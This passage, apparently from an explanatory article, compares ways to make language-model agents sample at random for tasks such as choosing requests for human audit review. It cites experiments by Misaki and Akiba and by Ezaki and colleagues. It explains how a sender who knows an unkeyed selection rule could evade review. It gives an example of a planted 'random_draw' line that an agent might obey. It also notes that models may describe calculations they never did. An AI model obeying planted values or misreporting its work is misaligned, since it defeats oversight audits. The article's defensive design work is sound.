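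The key has to be hard to guess. The toy hash has only 101 keys that give different results, and when the target probability is 1/3, a wrong key still gives the correct prediction about five times in nine. After eight observed choices, about one wrong key would still fit on average. A 128-bit key has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to test. Real systems also use a stronger construction, such as HMAC, instead of simple cubes.

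Hiding the rule matters a lot in an audit. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that if a fair lottery picks 1% of requests for review, someone who sends 300 fraudulent requests has a 95% chance of having at least one reviewed. A sender who knows an unkeyed rule and chooses the identifiers can reduce that chance to zero.

A keyed hash still returns the same output for the same identifier, so a sender who learns that a request escaped review knows that another request with the same identifier will too. The system therefore has to issue identifiers itself and accept each one only once.

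One advantage of this repetition is that nobody can repeat the draw until they like the result, because a copy that crashes and restarts with the same request and copy number makes the same choice again.

Ordinary code should do the hashing, because a model makes mistakes in long calculations and could reveal the key, which would have to be in its prompt. Ezaki and colleagues suggest making the selection in code, with a secret salt if the decisions need to be stable, but did not test this.

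### When copies should agree

Operators sometimes want identical choices, such as when several services should record the same sample of requests. Each service's record of its work on a request is called a span, and the spans of one request form a trace, which is hard to use if any are missing. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, a specification still in development, solves this by having every service base its choice for a given request on the same random number.

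That number is usually the last 14 hexadecimal digits of the trace ID, a 32-digit identifier sent with the request. Trace Context Level 2, a draft W3C web standard, includes a flag that marks these digits as random. OpenTelemetry plans for its software to generate such IDs and set the flag by default. If a trace ID is not random, a separate random number can be sent with the request instead.

To keep a share p of all traces, a service calculates a threshold of (1 − p) × 2⁵⁶ and keeps a span if its random number is at least that high. This threshold rule selects values from the top of the range and uses the last digits, where a UUIDv7 also has its random part.

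For example, suppose the trace ID is b48244e12586475cb983e1449b9e438d. Its last 14 digits, 83e1449b9e438d, correspond to 0.515 on a scale from 0 to 1. A service that keeps half of all traces has a threshold of 0.5, so it keeps this one. A service that keeps a third has a threshold of 0.667, so it drops this trace.

The first service keeps every trace that the second keeps, so the operator gets complete records of a third of all traces, compared with a sixth if the services chose independently. OpenTelemetry calls such decisions consistent, meaning that if a service keeps a trace at one probability, every service with the same or a higher probability keeps it too.

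The services must also use the same calculation. An earlier OpenTelemetry sampler did not specify the exact method, so versions for different programming languages could give different results for the same trace ID. Models can give different results from the same identifiers for the same reason, as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 often did.

Anyone who sees a trace ID can predict whether a service will record the trace. This rarely matters for performance measurements, but it would defeat an audit.

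### Strings that the model writes itself

In the third method, which doesn't use the identifier, Misaki and Akiba prompt the model to write a complex random string, work out its choice from the whole string, and then answer. In the comparison prompt, they also asked the model to reason before answering, so the string was the main difference.

They tested five models on five target distributions: a fair coin, a coin with a 30% chance of heads, rock-paper-scissors with equal probabilities, rock-paper-scissors with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%, and nine options, eight with a probability of 8% each and the ninth with 36%. They collected ten batches of 100 answers for each combination.

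The table shows the average total variation distance from the target for the two uneven distributions with the fewest and the most options.

| Model | Uneven coin, direct choice | Uneven coin, own string | Nine options, direct choice | Nine options, own string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
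| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |

A model that always picked the most likely option would score 0.300 on the coin and 0.640 on the nine options, so several of these models almost always picked it when they chose directly. A conventional random number generator scored 0.040 and 0.128. When they used their own strings, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 scored close to the generator.

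The strings also reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of distance, by 51% to 99% in 24 of the 25 combinations. The exception was QwQ-32B on the fair coin, where the model sometimes used only the first character of the string, which was nearly always 7.

The improvement was much smaller when the answer could be any number between 0 and 1. This test measured the largest gap between the observed and intended share of answers below any given value. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap fell only from 0.22 to 0.19, while 100 truly random draws would give an average gap of about 0.09.

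Misaki and Akiba also compared the method with several alternatives, using DeepSeek-R1 and between 2 and 64 options. The alternatives were raising the temperature, giving the model examples of random answers, having it make 100 choices in sequence, and rotating through 50 rewordings of the prompt with the options shuffled. The model's own strings gave the best results throughout. Rewording and shuffling came closest when the odds were equal, because it removed the model's preference for certain positions in the list, but it did worse when the odds were unequal.

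In another variant, the researchers put a string into the prompt themselves, either the same one every time or a fresh one for each answer. A fixed string cannot produce variation by itself. Fresh strings improved the results, but when the odds were unequal, they did not match the strings the model wrote. Misaki and Akiba think a model writes strings of a length and type it can easily handle.

#### Play against pattern-seeking bots

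Rock-paper-scissors matches tested whether an opponent could exploit the language model's choices. The opponents were ten strong bots from a public collection, and they looked for patterns in both sides' earlier moves. The language model did not see these moves. Each match had 100 games, scored as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

When the model wrote its own strings, its average score was close to zero. A player who picks every move at random has an expected score of zero against any opponent, with a typical deviation of about 8 points per match, so the strings were good enough to stop these bots from gaining an advantage. The model did worse when the prompt asked for unpredictable moves without mentioning a string, and it lost consistently when it could play however it liked.

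However, the bots saw only past moves. An opponent who could read the string before moving could work out the choice from it, just as with a visible identifier. Running the same model would not help the opponent, because that run would normally produce a different string.

#### Small models and missing calculations

The method needs a model that can do the arithmetic. Qwen3-8B improved on all five distributions, but smaller models from the same family got worse on some of them. On the fair coin, the Jensen-Shannon divergence rose about fivefold for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. Small models with extra training in reasoning did better, including a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that improved on every distribution.

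A much shorter prompt worked about as well, as long as it told the model to write out how it used the string. Misaki and Akiba warn that without this instruction, a reasoning model may describe a calculation it never did.

#### Why the sampler must differ between copies

Any randomness in the string a model writes comes from the prompt or from the sampler's random picks, so copies with the same prompt write different strings only if their samplers make different picks. Misaki and Akiba define the task so that every call has its own sampler seed.

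If four copies run at temperature 0, or with the same sampler seed, they write the same string and make the same choice, unless noise in the server hardware changes the output. The same happens if the software saves the first copy's response and reuses it for the other three. In each case, the string looks random to anyone who reads only one response.

When the samplers do differ, copies can choose independently even if they share a record. Each batch in the main test contained 100 answers to the same prompt, in effect from 100 copies with identical input. If the prompt alone had determined the choice, all 100 answers would have been the same. But the prompts contained no record identifiers, so the test did not measure whether a model would ignore an identifier and use its own string.

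### Random numbers supplied by code

The fourth method gives the agent a random number that ordinary code has just drawn, so the agent only has to compare it with the target rate. In the group task, all three models had already done this without error. Ezaki and colleagues also tried the method in their audit task, in which an agent decides whether one customer request should go to human review.

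Study 4 added a field called `random_draw`, which the prompt did not explain, to requests that already had identifiers. Half of the draws were below the target of 1% or 0.5%, so the test covered both decisions equally. The four models followed the draw in 383 of 384 answers. They ignored low identifiers when the draw was high, although GPT-6 Sol had selected most requests with low identifiers when there was no draw. Study 6 renamed the field `nonce`, a technical term for a value meant to be used once, and the result was again 383 of 384.

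Study 7 used ordinary random draws, which are rarely below 1%. Each model received the same 1,008 requests.

| Model | Answers that followed the draw | Low draws selected | Other requests selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 1,008 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1,008 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,007 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,004 | 6 of 6 | 4 |

The high totals are limited evidence, because an agent that never selected anything would also have followed the draw in 1,002 cases. Only the six low draws test whether a model selects when it should. Each model passed all six, but a model that missed a third of low draws would still pass all six about 9% of the time. Study 4 provides better evidence, with 192 low draws across the four models and at most one miss.

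The errors also differed. Claude's extra selection had a draw of 0.0114, just above the threshold. Gemini's four extra selections all had draws above 0.99, so it may sometimes have mistaken the top of the range for the part to select. If it selected every draw above 0.99 as well as those below the threshold, it would review about twice as many requests as the policy requires.

#### What the draw must be like

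A supplied draw provides all three properties only if each copy gets its own draw for each decision and the number has enough digits. If the code draws one number per record and sends it to four copies, they will all make the same choice, as they did with a shared identifier. With one decimal place, the lowest value, 0.0, comes up 10% of the time, so the agent cannot select 1% of requests.

Ezaki and colleagues add that senders must not be able to influence or predict the draws. Code should therefore generate the number after the sender submits the request, and put it where the sender cannot write. Otherwise, a sender could include a line such as "random_draw: 0.73" in a message, and the agent might use it. The experiments did not test this kind of attack.

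An agent could also request random numbers through a tool, but this adds a step that can fail. Misaki and Akiba tested these methods on tasks with many good answers, such as writing a story, and counted how many of eight responses from DeepSeek-R1 were clearly different. The average was 4.7 with an ordinary prompt, 5.7 with a random number tool, 6.0 with a supplied random string and 6.2 with a string the model wrote itself. The tool did worse than either kind of string partly because the model often used the wrong function names or arguments.

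For a simple audit, the code can compare the draw with the target rate and make the selection without the model. Giving the draw to the model makes sense when the odds depend on the model's judgement, for example if it should send 20% of suspicious requests and 1% of ordinary ones to review.

#### Forbidding the identifier without replacing it

Telling an agent not to use the identifier is not enough. When Ezaki and colleagues changed the policy in study 4 to ban using the request's fields, the models stopped selecting requests for review, choosing none of the 96 each received.

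The zeros alone do not prove that the models had stopped selecting at random. Half of the 96 requests had a target of 1% and half a target of 0.5%. A fair lottery would select none of them about 49% of the time for one model, and about 5.5% of the time for all four. But the models also selected nothing in another 384 answers when the prompt contained no identifier, and a fair lottery would produce zeros in both sets only about 0.3% of the time. Most likely, the models had no other way to make a rare random choice.

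The ban covered every field, not just the identifier, so taken literally it would also rule out a supplied random number. A developer who wants to keep the identifier out of the decision should tell the agent which field to use instead.

### The four methods compared

| Method | Calibration | Independence between copies | Unpredictability | Same choice if repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salted hash of the identifier | Yes, over many different identifiers | Only if copies have different identifiers or copy numbers | No, if the observer knows the salt and the identifier | Yes |
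| Keyed hash of the identifier | Yes, over many different identifiers | Only if copies have different identifiers or copy numbers | Yes, while the key is secret and each identifier is new | Yes |
| String that the model writes | Close, if the model uses the whole string and calculates correctly | Yes, if each copy's sampler makes its own random picks | Yes, while the string and the sampler's picks are hidden | No |
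| Supplied draw | Yes, if the model follows the draw | Yes, if each copy gets its own draw | Yes, if outsiders cannot see, foresee or influence the draw | Only if the system stores the draw |
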